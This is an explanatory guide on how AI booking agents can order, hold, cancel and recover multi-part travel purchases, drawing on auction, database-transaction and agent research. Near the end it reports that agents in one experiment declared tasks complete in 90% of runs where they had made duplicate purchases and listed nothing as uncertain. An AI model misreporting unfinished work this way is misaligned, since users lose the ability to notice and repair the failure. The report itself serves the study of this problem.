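If the flight becomes more expensive while the agent is buying other parts, the agent may need to buy it earlier. Suppose the fare rises by *d* dollars each time the agent tries to buy another part. Leaving the flight until last costs an extra 0.432 × 2*d* on average, while buying it second costs an extra 0.54*d*. The original order has a $25.20 advantage, so it remains better until *d* reaches about $78. A typical small fare increase therefore doesn't justify buying the flight before the room.

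The Trading Agent Competition tested this trade-off in changing markets. *ATTac-2000* (Stone, Littman and colleagues, 2011) describes the winner of the first competition, held in 2000. Flight prices were as likely to fall as to rise, so the program waited until the end to buy flights and used the time to learn about hotel prices.

The next year, the organisers made flight prices tend to rise. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (Stone, Schapire and colleagues, 2011) describes a new program, ATTac-2001, which weighed the expected rise in each fare against the benefit of waiting. To estimate that benefit, it simulated many possible sets of hotel prices and calculated how much it would gain from being able to choose a different flight. If the same flight was best every time, waiting had no benefit and the program bought it at once.

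The researchers also compared ATTac-2001 with EarlyBidder, a program that chose its whole plan at the start and bid very high for everything in it. Neither strategy was always better. When one EarlyBidder played against seven ATTac-2001 agents, it averaged 2,869 points, while the different versions of ATTac-2001 averaged 2,494 to 2,614. When seven EarlyBidders played against one ATTac-2001, they drove up hotel prices and averaged −4,880 points, while ATTac-2001 averaged 2,431. The researchers suspect that early commitment works well when prices are stable and badly when they vary a lot, which fits the theory of option value.

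Buying flights before hotels could lead to a large loss if something went wrong. In the 2001 final, a program from Southampton crashed after buying many flights but no hotel rooms, and lost over 3,000 points in that game. This reduced its average over 24 games from 3,531 to 3,253.

A price rise is especially harmful when the agent has already bought most of a bundle. Once it has paid for the ticket and hotel room, it can't recover that money, and the flight is worth up to $1,000 to the user. If the fare jumped to $900, the agent should still buy the flight, even though the whole trip would then cost $1,250. ATTac-2000 did this, often bidding over $1,000 for a hotel room after paying for the flights. Since one missing night would ruin the trip, it bid the full amount for each night separately and risked spending more on rooms than the trip was worth. An agent can limit this risk by checking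 how volatile the later prices are before it buys the first part.

### Exchanging one booking for another

The bundle rule doesn't apply directly to exchanges, because the customer already has something useful. Cancelling the basic-economy ticket first could have left the customer with no flight, while booking the new flight first could have left them paying for two.

To compare these risks, let *p* be the chance of getting the new booking and *D* the loss from ending up with neither booking. Let *h* be the cost of holding both for a while, *q* the chance that the old booking can't then be cancelled, and *R* the refund lost in that case. If *q* is small, the new booking should come first if approximately

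$$p\,(h+qR)<(1-p)\,D.$$

Suppose *p* is 0.9, *D* is $400, *h* is $10, *q* is 0.02 and *R* is $250. Booking first has an expected cost of $13.50, compared with about $40 for cancelling first. Cancelling first is cheaper only if the chance of getting the new booking is above about 96%. Even then, the customer faces a small chance of a large loss, which many people would pay a few dollars to avoid.

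Network engineers call this approach "make-before-break". *Extensions to RSVP for LSP Tunnels* (Awduche et al., 2001), a technical standard for internet traffic, describes how to move data to a new route without interrupting the flow. The network sets up the new route, transfers the traffic, and only then removes the old one. If the two routes share a link, the network may count the reserved capacity twice and reject the new route for lack of space, so the standard lets both routes share one reservation.

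The same problem can arise with bookings. A customer who wants to add a night at a full hotel may find the longer stay unavailable because their own booking occupies the last room. A card limit can also prevent a customer from paying for two flights at once. In these cases, the agent should look for a way to change the existing booking in one step, so that the customer keeps the old booking until the seller confirms the new one.

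Sometimes the seller forbids double booking. The *booking policies* that the US airline Breeze publishes for travel agencies prohibit booking two or more flights for a traveller who can use only one, and allow Breeze to cancel duplicates. An agent that books the new flight before cancelling the old one could therefore lose a reservation it was trying to protect. It should ask for a direct change if the airline offers one. Otherwise, just before cancelling, it can check that the new seat is available, or it can look for a replacement on another airline.

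Releasing the old item first can be right when releasing it is the slow or uncertain step. Homeowners who move face this choice, since they may own two homes for a while if they buy first, or none if they sell first. *Buying First or Selling First in Housing Markets* (Moen, Nenov and Sniekers, 2021) shows in a model that if both outcomes are worse than staying in the old home, the owner should do the slower transaction first. The owner can then wait in the old home during that transaction, which shortens the time spent with two homes or none.

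Data from Copenhagen fit this reasoning. The share of movers who bought first rose during the housing boom of 2004–2006, when homes sold quickly, and fell sharply in the bust that followed. Most travel bookings take seconds to cancel, but finding a replacement is uncertain, so the new booking should come first. But if the customer has to resell a non-refundable concert ticket, and tickets for another night are plentiful, it may be better to sell the old ticket first.

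## What do holds and cancellation rights change?

So far, each part of the trip has been final once the agent pays for it. But many sellers will hold a seat for a few hours or let a guest cancel a room for a small fee. These terms lower the reversal cost of a part, which can change the best order as well as the expected loss.

### How a hold works

A hold is a temporary reservation that lapses unless the buyer confirms it. It usually takes four steps:

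1. *Request.* The agent names the item and the dates and asks the seller to keep it.
2. *Grant.* The seller checks its stock and either refuses or replies with a price, a reference number and an expiry time.
3. *Confirmation.* The agent pays before the hold expires. Only this step is a commitment.
4. *Release.* If the plan changes, the agent tells the seller, who can offer the item to someone else at once. If the agent does nothing, the seller releases the item when the hold expires.

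If the agent could hold all three parts of the trip, it would confirm them only after every seller had agreed. The order of the requests would then not affect the stranded cost, and the average gain would rise from $110.40 to $151.20, the same as with perfectly reliable look-ups. A small risk would remain because the agent confirms the holds one at a time, so one payment could fail after another has gone through. Two-phase commit, a method for making several databases save a change together or not at all, deals with this risk inside a company, but separate sellers rarely offer it to a customer.

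### Holds that do not block other buyers

A hotel that holds its last room for one guest has to turn others away. It can instead offer a non-blocking hold, which lets several guests hold the same room until one of them pays.

Intel submitted a design for such holds to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Roberts, Collier and colleagues (*Tentative Hold Protocol Part 2*, 2001) intended it for interdependent purchases from several businesses. W3C's *Team Comment on the Tentative Hold Protocol Submission* gives the example of a vacation package.

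In this design, the buyer's software requests a hold from the seller's software, which checks whether the item is available and applies the seller's rules to decide whether to grant the hold and for how long. The seller's system then monitors the item and, if a customer buys it, notifies everyone else with a hold on it that their hold is no longer valid. It also notifies buyers when their holds expire. Buyers can check a hold's status or cancel it at any time.

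The protocol was meant to let buyers check every price before paying for anything, and replace a sold-out item without losing their holds on the rest. Sellers kept control of their stock and could give some customers longer holds than others. They could also warn a valued customer that someone else was holding an item, so that the valued customer could buy it first. Requesting a hold on a room could therefore make an agent more likely to lose it.

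Mountain (2001), replying for Intel on a W3C mailing list, stressed that the protocol marks items as held but does not lock them. Roberts and colleagues wrote that it makes coordination easier but does not guarantee it, and suggested using it before a stricter transaction protocol.

W3C published Intel's Tentative Hold Protocol as a note for discussion, without endorsing it, and passed it to a working group only as a use case for a different protocol. It never became a W3C standard. In *Tentative Hold Protocol?*, Alastair Green thought it covered part of what the Business Transaction Protocol already did. His company was working on that rival standard, but he called Intel's design thought-provoking and warned that his reading was preliminary.

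Eric Newcomer also objected that after a failure, one side might believe an order had gone through while the other did not. bhaugen (2002) replied that the buyer could look up the order on the web, or the seller could report the failure through a separate channel. In the same period, Baker was more interested in businesses with no prior relationship, and thought tentative holds suited them better than two-phase commit. Most travel bookings involve such businesses, and an airline has no reason to let an unknown hotel delay its sales.

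For an agent, a non-blocking hold works like a look-up that stays up to date. In the earlier example where every part looked available, the best order had an expected stranded cost of only about $7. Blocking holds would remove that $7 too, but would disadvantage other buyers. Blocking holds matter much more for popular events, where a seat can disappear between the notice and the payment.

### What a refundable room is worth

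Suppose the hotel in the three-part trip charges $20 to cancel instead of keeping the full $150. The ordering rule uses the price minus any refund, so the room's value falls from 600 to 20 × 0.8/0.2 = 80. This is below the ticket's 300, and the room moves to first place. The agent loses $20 if it gets the room but no ticket, and $220 if it gets both but no flight:

$$0.8\times0.4\times20 + 0.8\times0.6\times0.1\times220 = 6.40+10.56 = 16.96.$$

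The expected stranded cost was $40.80 when the room was non-refundable. If the agent accepted the new terms but still bought the ticket first, the cost would fall to $34.56. Most of the saving therefore comes from changing the order, which is worthwhile as long as the cancellation fee is below $75.

Refundable rates usually cost more. If the surcharge is *x*, the user pays it only when the whole trip goes ahead, because cancelling costs $20 either way. The refundable rate is better if

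$$0.432\,x < 40.80-16.96, \quad\text{or}\quad x < 55.19.$$

The agent should therefore pay up to about $205 for a refundable room instead of $150 for a nonrefundable one. If the refundable rate didn't change the order of the steps, it would be worth only about $14 more than the nonrefundable rate. Nonrefundable cancellation cover that the user must buy with the room is worth at most about $30, because the user pays for it even when the trip falls through.

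The right to cancel a flight has an even larger effect on the order. Suppose the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours and the agent can try to buy everything else in that time:

| Terms | Best order | Expected stranded cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Everything non-refundable | Ticket, hotel, flight | $40.80 |
| Hotel cancellable for $20 | Hotel, ticket, flight | $16.96 |
| Flight cancellable for free | Flight, ticket, hotel | $21.60 |
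| Both | Flight, hotel, ticket | $5.76 |

With both rights, the best order is the one that was worst when everything was non-refundable. The agent first secures the parts it can give back, then buys the non-refundable ticket last. If the hotel also waived its $20 fee, the stranded cost would be zero.

The table also shows that cancellation rights partly substitute for one another. Once the flight is free to cancel, a refundable room is worth about $37 extra instead of $55, so an agent should not price each right separately and add up the results.

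These figures assume that the agent cancels in time. If it fails to do so in a share *m* of cases, the flight's average reversal cost is 300*m* dollars instead of zero. With a non-refundable hotel, buying the flight first is still best if *m* is below about 11%. A reliable agent should easily manage that, but one that loses track of its bookings between sessions might not.

### Why holds have to overlap

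A hold is useful only if it lasts until the agent has secured the other parts. Suppose the seller of part *i* grants a hold at time *s*ᵢ that lasts for *d*ᵢ. If the agent hears from the last seller at time *T* and then needs time *c* to confirm everything, every hold must satisfy

$$s_i+d_i \ge T+c.$$

For example, the airline might hold a fare for 24 hours, the hotel might hold a room for two hours, and the ticket site might hold a seat for ten minutes. Each hold takes eight minutes to arrange. If the agent starts with the seat, it gets that hold at minute 8 and loses it at minute 18, while it is still arranging the last hold. If it starts with the flight and ends with the seat, it has all three holds at minute 24 and then has ten minutes to pay. A user who wants to approve the final price has to answer within those ten minutes.

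The agent should add the time needed to obtain each hold to the length of the hold, and start with the largest total. If the holds take about equally long to obtain, this means requesting the longest one first. For example, a venue that takes three days to answer and then holds a date for one day comes before an airline that immediately holds a fare for two days.

Cancellation deadlines can force a decision before the agent has the information it wants. Suppose the agent has paid $150 for the room and can cancel it for $20 until Friday, but event tickets go on sale on Saturday. On Friday it can recover $130 or keep a room that may prove useless. Let *q* be the chance of getting a ticket, and suppose cancelling means giving up the trip. Keeping the room is then worth

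$$q\,(0.9\times700-200)=430q.$$

The agent should keep the room if *q* is above about 30%. With the original chance of 60%, keeping it is worth $258. The agent has to calculate this before Friday's deadline, because it can't get a refund afterwards.

### What sellers offer now

The 24-hour US rule on air tickets lets the airline offer either a free hold or free cancellation, so the agent needs to check whether it has to confirm the booking to keep it or cancel it to get a refund. According to the US Department of Transportation, the rule does not cover tickets bought through online travel agencies, although some have similar policies. An agent that books through such a site to save a few dollars may lose the right that made it safe to buy the flight first.

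Some airlines also sell longer holds, such as United's FareLock, which keeps a fare for several days for a fee. For the user waiting to hear about leave, holding the $300 fare for a week would raise the value of waiting from $145 to $175, so the agent should pay up to $30 for the hold. If there is also a 20% chance that the flight sells out in the meantime, waiting without a hold is worth $116, and the hold is worth up to $59.

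A card payment has its own kind of hold. The seller first asks the customer's bank to authorise the payment, and the bank sets the amount aside. The money moves only when the seller "captures" the payment, and an uncaptured authorisation expires, often after about a week. A travel company selling all three parts would reduce stranded costs if it agreed to capture the payments only once it had secured everything. An authorisation does not necessarily reserve the seller's room, though. A payment mandate, in which the user signs limits on what an agent may buy, does not reserve a room either. Several authorisations at once can also use up the user's credit limit and cause the last purchase to fail.

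Holds designed for AI agents are less developed. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and several retailers launched in January 2026, is an open standard that lets agents shop and check out on many sites. In a discussion in UCP's code repository, a contributor called hari-lgtm argued that the protocol handles ordinary products well because a shop needs to reduce its stock only when an order is complete. But two agents may want the same hotel room on the same night, and the one that doesn't get it needs to know immediately. The contributor therefore proposed a blocking hold with a time limit, which an agent would obtain before any negotiation.

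Another contributor, who had built UCP software for online shops, thought most services didn't need the hold. Two customers rarely want the same hairdresser's appointment at the same moment, so the shop could list its free slots and check again at checkout. Hotel rooms, event tickets and rental cars would still need the hold. A third contributor then built a working prototype in which the agent searches, holds and books, and reported that the hold added no noticeable delay even for simple bookings. In April 2026 the hold was still a proposal, so agents using the standard could compare prices at many shops but had no common way to hold a hotel room while they looked for a flight.

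### Contracts that either side can leave

A hotel's $20 cancellation fee is a simple version of the levelled commitment contract, which the computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser developed for automated negotiation. The two sides agree in advance on a penalty for each of them, and either can leave by paying its own. A very high penalty makes the contract binding in practice, while a penalty of zero lets a side leave for free.

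A cancellation penalty lets either side leave the contract without having to prove anything. The traveller cancels if the room is no longer worth keeping, and the hotel cancels if it gets a much better offer. If the contract instead listed the events that allow someone to leave, such as a cancelled concert, the two sides would have to foresee every such event and agree on whether it had happened.

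The penalty has to match what the other side would lose. Suppose the user has already bought the ticket and the flight, has agreed to pay $150 for the room on arrival, and can't find another. Someone else then offers the hotel $400 for it. If the hotel's penalty is $100, it gains $150 by canceling. The user saves $150 and receives $100, but loses a trip worth $1,000 and is $750 worse off. A penalty of $850 would fully compensate the user, and the hotel would cancel only for an offer above $1,000. Ordinary hotels are unlikely to agree to that, because the penalty depends on purchases they had no part in.

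Penalties also give both sides a reason to delay cancelling. A traveller who no longer needs the room could cancel by paying $20, but would receive $100 if the hotel cancelled first. The hotel can reason in the same way, so a contract that neither side wants may survive. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001), Sandholm and Lesser showed that contracts with such penalties can still make both sides better off than binding ones. They can also enable deals that at least one side would refuse if it could never cancel.

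Most consumer contracts are less balanced, and an agent can rarely negotiate the penalties, but it can compare them when choosing a seller. A seller that can cancel a booking and owe only a refund is a risky choice for one part of a bundle, especially if the other parts are non-refundable.

### Why sellers object to agents

Free holds can encourage an agent to reserve far more than the user needs. Suppose an agent holds a $150 room at each of five hotels overnight and uses only one. If each unused hold has a 10% chance of leaving empty a room that would otherwise have sold, the other four hotels lose 4 × 0.1 × $150 = $60 on average. The user pays none of this, so an agent that considers only the user's money would hold all five rooms even if the extra choice were worth only $5 to the user. A $15 fee for each unused hold would make the user cover the expected loss.

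Restaurants already complain about a similar problem, because most table reservations are free. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, said that AI bookings were the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five for a party of two. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, relays this from the magazine Grub Street and adds that customers respond to cancellation fees with long, legalistic emails demanding a refund. Barmann also watched a month of tables at a San Francisco restaurant disappear within about 90 seconds and suspected bots. These are anecdotes without cancellation rates, and a popular restaurant can fill quickly without bots.

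The booking platform Resy says that bots and unauthorised resellers often lead to no-shows and late cancellations. It deactivates accounts, cancels suspicious reservations and blocks bot traffic.

In August 2026 Resy banned an entrepreneur whose AI agent had looked for a table at a New York steakhouse "hundreds of times every hour of the day" (Jackson, 2026, *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, citing CNN). Searching for a table is a read step and takes nothing from other diners, but the ban shows that too many searches can lose the user an account that later steps depend on. An agent that needs to monitor availability should check less often or use an alert if the site offers one.

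Airlines have gone further. Delta was already preventing agents from booking tickets in October 2026, according to a report by The Verge summarised in *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work* (Owen, 2026). United banned agents from booking flights for travellers the following month (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, 2026).

United's reasons for restricting AI agents have little to do with speculative holds. United Airlines warns in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) that customers who share their passwords with an assistant may expose sensitive information, and that the assistant may make unintended purchases or spend their air miles. It adds that automated actions could break federal rules. At check-in, for example, a human has to confirm that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.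 This last reason applies only to check-in, so it doesn't explain why an agent shouldn't book a seat. The restrictions also cover travel agencies and price-comparison sites, so an agent can't avoid them by booking elsewhere.

The contract prohibits using AI agents to "make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy other products, and its definition of an agent applies even if the passenger approves every action. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warns that the wording could also affect tools that search for flights bookable with miles.

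Sellers are more willing to accept agents when they control how the agents connect. Resy lets people book tables inside ChatGPT. Its competitor OpenTable seated 190,000 diners through a similar connection in September 2026, the connection's first full month, according to EconoTimes' *OpenTable's ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September* (2026).

These rules affect the order of purchases because a cancellation right helps an agent only if someone can use it in time. Under United's terms, an agent can't cancel a ticket that the user bought, since that would count as servicing the ticket. The user would have to cancel it. Before an agent plans around a free cancellation, it should check whether it is allowed to cancel. If it isn't, and the user will be asleep or on a plane when the deadline passes, the agent should treat the ticket as non-refundable.

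## What should an agent do when a task fails halfway?

Good ordering and cancellation rights reduce losses, but a flight can still sell out after the agent has paid for everything else. The agent then has to cancel what it has bought, find another way to finish, or stop and explain what happened. Database researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s, because banks face it whenever a transfer involves two computers and one fails.

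### Making every seller promise first

The strictest method is two-phase commit. In the first phase, a coordinating program asks every party to prepare, and each one either refuses or promises to complete its part when told to. In the second phase, the coordinator tells them all to proceed if every party has promised. If any party has refused, it tells the others to drop the task.

For the three-part trip, the airline, the hotel and the ticket site would all promise to complete their bookings before any of them charged the user, so the user would pay nothing if the event was sold out. But every seller would have to support this method. *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava, 2001) explains why independent systems often don't. Some can't promise a change without making it, and they may cancel their part without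 consulting anyone. A system that can make such a promise then has to wait for the coordinator, and the wait can block other work for a long time. The hotel, for example, would have to keep its last room off sale until the ticket site had answered. Where a seller offers holds, an agent can use one as a limited substitute for this promise.

### Undoing the finished steps

In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting long transactions, which tie up a database and delay shorter ones. Each becomes a series of short transactions, called a saga. Each short transaction commits on its own, and other users' transactions can run in between. If the saga can't finish, the system runs compensating transactions to offset the steps that have already committed.

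Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to AI agents. They pair each step *T*ᵢ with a compensating action *C*ᵢ and run the compensating actions in reverse. If step *j* fails, the full sequence is

$$T_1,\,T_2,\,\ldots,\,T_{j-1},\,C_{j-1},\,\ldots,\,C_2,\,C_1.$$

For example, an agent might book a flight with free cancellation, then a hotel room with a $20 cancellation fee, and then find that the event has sold out. It cancels the room and then the flight, and the user loses $20.

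Undoing steps in reverse order is the safe default because a later step may rely on an earlier one. If the hotel gives a discount to the airline's passengers, cancelling the flight first could raise the price of the room. When two bookings don't depend on each other, their cancellation deadlines matter more than the order in which they were made. If free cancellation ends in five minutes for the flight and on Friday for the hotel, the agent should cancel the flight first.

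A saga can bring the user back to roughly where they started only if every finished step has a compensating action. Buying a non-refundable event ticket has none, so the agent needs a rule for when in the saga to buy it.

### At most one pivot

In 1990, Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues proposed transactions that combine steps the system can compensate for and steps it can't, and that can switch to another provider when one fails. In *A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (1992), Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues also allowed steps that the system retries instead of undoing. *Ensuring Relaxed Atomicity for Flexible Transactions in Multidatabase Systems* (1994) examines the order in which such steps must commit.

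Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava sort the steps into three classes:

- A *compensatable* step has a compensating action.
- A *retriable* step is certain to succeed eventually if the system keeps trying.
- A *pivot* step is neither. Their example is a non-refundable plane ticket, which the buyer can't return and which may never become available.

The agent runs the compensatable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If the pivot or any step before it fails, the agent undoes the steps it has completed. Once the pivot has succeeded, the agent repeats each remaining step until it works. Either way, the task doesn't end halfway. The rule allows at most one pivot, because a second one could fail after the first had succeeded.

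In a $100 transfer between two banks, for example, the withdrawal has to come before the deposit. The withdrawal may fail because the account is short of money, but once it succeeds, the bank can easily put the $100 back. The deposit is certain to succeed eventually, but the bank can't safely reverse it because the recipient may have already spent the money.

The original three-part trip doesn't fit the rule. It has three pivots, because all three parts are non-refundable and none is certain to be available. Whichever part the agent buys first, the others can still fail and leave it with a stranded purchase. The chance of this is 17% if the agent starts with the ticket, 37% if it starts with the room and 47% if it starts with the flight.

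The pivot rule is a special case of the bundle rule. Both rules put parts with free cancellation first and parts that are certain to succeed last, but the bundle rule is more useful for shopping because it can also rank several pivots and account for cancellation fees. For example, a room with a $100 cancellation fee is still compensatable, so the pivot rule puts it before the ticket. If the agent buys a non-refundable flight last, the expected stranded cost is $46.40 with the room first and $38.40 with the ticket first.

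Alternatives bring a task closer to what the rule requires. In a travel example from Zhang and colleagues, a customer pays the fare from either of two accounts, buys a non-refundable plane ticket, and then rents a car or, failing that, books a seat in a limousine. No single rental firm is certain to have a car, but with enough fallbacks the agent can be almost sure of finding transport, so it can leave that step until after buying the plane ticket. In the earlier example, adding a second hotel similarly raised the chance of finding a room from 0.8 to 0.98.

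### Sagas for AI agents

Unlike a database, an AI agent may forget what it has done. In Chang and Geng's example, one agent books a flight and another books a hotel. When the flight is later cancelled, nobody connects the two bookings, so the hotel booking stays active.

SagaLLM therefore keeps records outside the conversation. It stores the bookings, a log of every step with the reasons for it and the way to reverse it, and a graph of which steps depend on which. When a step fails, the system uses the graph to find which steps it has to compensate for. Separate agents, each with only a small amount of text to read, check the plan at critical points. Chang and Geng argue that these checkers are needed because models lose track of details in long conversations, which is reason enough to use them. They also cite Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but those are about formal proof systems and don't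 show that a language model can't check a detail such as a hotel date.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on problems such as a Thanksgiving dinner, where the turkey has to be in the oven by 2 p.m. and someone has to watch it, and a wedding, where a traffic alert disrupts the guests' errands. They report that it kept plans consistent after a disruption much better than language models working alone. Because these are scheduling problems, the results are weak evidence about recovering money from sellers.

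Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built Atomix, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and controls when each action becomes final. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the reservations through immediately because it can cancel them, but it holds the email in a queue and tells the agent it has done so. If all the reservations succeed, Atomix sends the email. If the flight fails, it deletes the email and cancels the reservations, starting with those that depend on others. It also waits for any earlier work on the same bookings to finish, so that two agents don't act on outdated information.

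The researchers tested recovery on τ-bench's shop tasks with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, by deliberately making tool calls fail. At a 30% failure rate, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or other residue. Six of the seven alternatives, including a plain saga, completed between 0% and 7%. The seventh, which restores a saved state of the agent and continues from there, completed 16 tasks, and the two methods were still statistically tied on the full set of 114. Atomix's clearest advantage was in a separate email test, because restoring an agent's saved state can't recall an email. Atomix blocked all 500 messages that should not have gone out and sent all 500 that should have.

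Blocking those 500 emails depended on someone having correctly labelled the email tool as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi's review found that such labels are often debatable. Holding an action back also works better for an email than for a purchase, because a seat may sell while the agent waits. If a task has several irreversible steps, Atomix releases them one at a time, so a later one can still fail after earlier ones have gone through. Mohammadi and colleagues say that software working above the level of the tools can't prevent this when the tools belong to different providers. The original trip, with its three pivots, is such a case.

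*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) instead describes a data-analysis agent that checks each result before making it permanent. In each cycle, the agent explores the data with code that can't change anything, carries out a step, and then validates the result. If the result passes, the system adds it to the permanent record; otherwise, it discards the attempt and tries again.

One of the validation tests measures how confident the model is in its code, with and without the evidence from the exploration, using the average log-probability of the code's tokens. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, and the system rechecks the code. In preliminary experiments, the complete system did 10.6% better than leading agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code.

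That result comes from data analysis, where throwing away a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A booking agent could copy the read-only exploration and, before paying, check its dates and prices against what it found. But it couldn't copy the retry, because repeating a purchase attempt may buy the same thing twice.

### Why cancelling is not undoing

Conditions can change between the original step and the compensating action. Zhang and colleagues assume that other users can see and change the results of a step before the system compensates for it. When an agent books a trip, for example, the hotel may turn away another guest while the agent holds the room. If the agent cancels the room and then tries to rebook it, somebody else may have taken it.

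Even a fully refunded charge can cause trouble. If a hotel charges a card twice and refunds one charge a few days later, the user may be unable to pay for the flight in the meantime. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) therefore counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate in a test of AI agents.

The compensating action can also fail. Zhang and colleagues assume that it will eventually succeed if the system keeps trying, but this doesn't hold when a cancellation has a deadline. If the airline's website is down for the last hour of the free-cancellation window, later attempts won't get the money back. The flight effectively changes from a compensatable step to a pivot when the window closes. An agent that relies on cancelling should leave time to retry and then check that the booking is gone.

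### When the agent doesn't know what happened

Sometimes the agent can't tell whether a step has failed. In one *AGIBenchmark* task, the agent has to book a traveller's train to a conference. Its first booking returns the status "submitted", with a message that the operator hasn't confirmed the result. The task has two versions, and this response is the same in both, but the ticket exists in only one. An agent that guesses could book a second ticket or carry on without one, but it can look at the list of bookings to check first.

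Fifteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempted this and eleven similar tasks. With normal replies, they completed 70 of 180 runs. With an unclear reply, they completed 67 of 180 if the action had taken effect, but only 14 of 180 if it hadn't. The two strongest models went from completing 11 of 12 tasks to completing about half of their runs.

Most of the failures came from ignoring unclear replies. An unclear reply appeared in 310 runs, and in 235 of those the agent neither looked up the affected action nor successfully retried it. In 214 of the 235, it submitted its work as finished. The action had taken effect in 119 of the 235 runs, and 52 of those still succeeded. None of the other 116 succeeded, so a test that included only cases where the action had taken effect would have hidden much of the error.

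Stronger models usually know that they should check, but checking isn't always enough. Li tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email, in nearly 26,000 runs. Six of them were frontier models, and they created duplicates at very different rates depending on what had happened to the first request:

| What happened to the first request | What the agent can see | Runs with a duplicate |
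|---|---|---:|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | The completed action | 0.5% |
| It was delayed and took effect later | Nothing yet | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | An ordinary success message | 74% |

In the delayed case, the agent looks up the action, finds nothing and tries again, and then both requests go through. This happened at rates from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Li proves that checking can't prevent this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. A delayed request looks exactly like a lost one, so an agent that would eventually retry a lost request will also retry a delayed one if the delay is long enough.

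Waiting helps if the delay is short and predictable. When requests always arrived 90 seconds late, waiting at least two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. The agent can therefore resend the request with the same key until it gets an answer, and the action won't happen twice if the original request arrives late. When every service in the experiment accepted keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

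The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The agent, or preferably the software around it, should therefore create one key for each intended purchase before the first attempt, save it, and reuse it for every retry. Buying a different seat is a new purchase and needs a new key. The payment company Stripe rejects a repeated key if the details have changed.

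Keys work only if the seller accepts them. Without one, the agent can ask the seller or the user, or report the purchase as uncertain. In Li's experiment, being able to check made frontier models too confident. They made more duplicates when a service let them check (28–31%) than when it didn't (13%), because without a way to check they usually asked a human.

Sometimes the agent has to decide before anyone can answer. Suppose it has bought the ticket and the room, it doesn't know whether the $300 flight went through, and the last seats are selling. Let *u* be the chance that the first request succeeds. Booking again wastes $300 if it does, and not booking again loses a flight worth $700 more than its price if it doesn't. The agent should therefore book again if

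$$300u < 700(1-u), \quad\text{or}\quad u < 0.7.$$

A duplicate booking counts as a failure in Li's experiment, but for this traveller it is better than missing the trip. It does even less harm if the airline allows free cancellation, though some airlines forbid duplicates.

### Going on or giving up

Now suppose the agent has bought the ticket for $200 and the hotel room for $150, and the $300 flight has definitely sold out. The only remaining flight costs $700. The user can resell the ticket for $120 but can't recover anything from the hotel.

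Going on is worth $1,000 − $700 = $300 from this point, and giving up is worth $120. The agent should therefore buy the flight, even though the whole trip then ends $50 down:

| Choice | Gain from now on | Result for the whole trip |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buy the $700 flight | +$300 | −$50 |
| Stop and resell the ticket | +$120 | −$230 |

The $350 already spent is the same in both rows, so it can't affect the choice. It would have mattered at the start, when an agent that knew the flight would cost $700 should not have bought anything. In general, if *V* is the value of the complete trip, *c* the cost of the missing parts and *s* the amount the user can recover by stopping, going on is better if

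$$V-c>s.$$

The limit on the fare is $880. At the $700 fare, the trip has to be worth more than $820 to the user, which may be easier to establish than its exact value. The new total of $1,050 is also far above the $650 the user expected to pay, so the agent may need to ask before spending the money.

A saga would handle this case badly. In Chang and Geng's travel example, a failed flight booking automatically triggers the cancellation of the related hotel and train bookings. That leaves the records consistent, but here automatic cancellation would leave the user $180 worse off than buying the expensive flight. An agent should compare these two choices before it cancels anything, since cancelling a room or reselling a ticket may rule out the better one.

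The agent could also wait. A $300 seat may come back tomorrow, but by then the $700 seat will be gone and the ticket will resell for only $40. If *p* is the chance of getting the cheaper seat, waiting is worth 700*p* + 40(1 − *p*), which is more than $300 if *p* is above about 39%. Waiting becomes much more attractive if the agent can put a hold on the $700 seat.

### Telling the user what is missing

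When an agent completes only part of a task, the user can repair the result only if they know it is incomplete, and current agents are poor at telling them. In Li's experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had created a duplicate. In 80% of those runs, they also listed nothing as uncertain, although the final report had a place for it.

To report the failure honestly, the agent should first say that the task is incomplete. In the example above, it would tell the user that it has bought the ticket and the room for $350, but the $300 flight sold out, so the user has no way to get there yet. It would then give the user's options with their full prices: buying the last flight for $700 more, which brings the total to $1,050, or reselling the ticket for about $120, which leaves a loss of about $230.

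The agent's report to the user should distinguish failed steps from steps with an unknown result. If a booking is unconfirmed, the report should say "the airline has not confirmed the booking" rather than "the flight is full", because a user who reads the second may buy another seat. For an unconfirmed step, the user needs the time of the request, any reference number and a way to check. Atomix makes a similar distinction for the people who run it, with separate labels for steps it has cleanly reversed, irreversible actions that took effect, and cancellations that failed or left a fee.

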